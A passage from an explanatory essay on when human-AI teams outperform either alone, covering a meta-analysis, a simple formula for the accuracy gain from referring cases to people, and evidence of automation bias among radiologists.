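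*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments covering many kinds of task. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| Who was better alone | Combination compared with the better one |
|---|---|
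| People | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

Combining people and machines reduced performance mainly in tasks that required a decision, and showed signs of improving it in tasks that involved creating content. One reading of the table is that people who are good at a task also judge well when to follow the machine, while people who are worse than the machine overrule it at the wrong moments. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they involve older systems. In most of them, people saw the machine's output and then decided, so they provide little evidence about an arrangement in which the machine settles clear cases alone and refers the rest to people.

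Requiring a person and a machine together to outperform the better of the two alone is also a demanding standard. Researchers can see afterwards which was more accurate, but a hospital that meets a new kind of patient does not know this beforehand. It may reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy to protect against a failure that it can't foresee.

The benefit of referring cases to a person follows from a simple sum. Suppose a system refers a share r of its cases. On those cases the machine alone would be right with probability m and a person alone with probability h. Referral changes the overall accuracy by

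r(h − m)

Referring cases to people improves overall accuracy only if they do better than the system on those cases, which are often the hard ones. Suppose a system refers 20% of cases and would have been right on 60% of those. A person who is right on 80% of them raises overall accuracy by 4 percentage points, but one who is right on 50% lowers it by 2. The remote assistant who misjudged a school bus in Austin shows that people can get referred cases wrong.

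Now suppose the person sees the machine's answer first and simply adopts it in a share k of the referred cases, regardless of whether it is right. The change becomes

r(1 − k)(h − m)

When k is 0.75, the gain falls from 4 points to 1. If the person always adopts the machine's answer, the gain disappears, even though a person now signs the decision.

People do sometimes defer this strongly to machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to 45% when the suggestion was wrong.

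Referral is most useful when the person has information that the machine lacks, such as a clinical history, and forms a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. Its usefulness also depends on the system referring the right cases. A reject option with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the formula's 0.84 for Professor X, so his case would not be referred, and someone who happened to know about the leg would have to step in unasked.

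Overbroad summaries escape referral in a similar way. Ilievski and colleagues expect that a human expert can easily catch facts that a language model invents. An omitted dose limit is harder to catch, because the summary still sounds like something a scientist might have written. To notice the omission, a reader has to compare the summary with the original paper, which most people who ask for a summary are trying to avoid reading.
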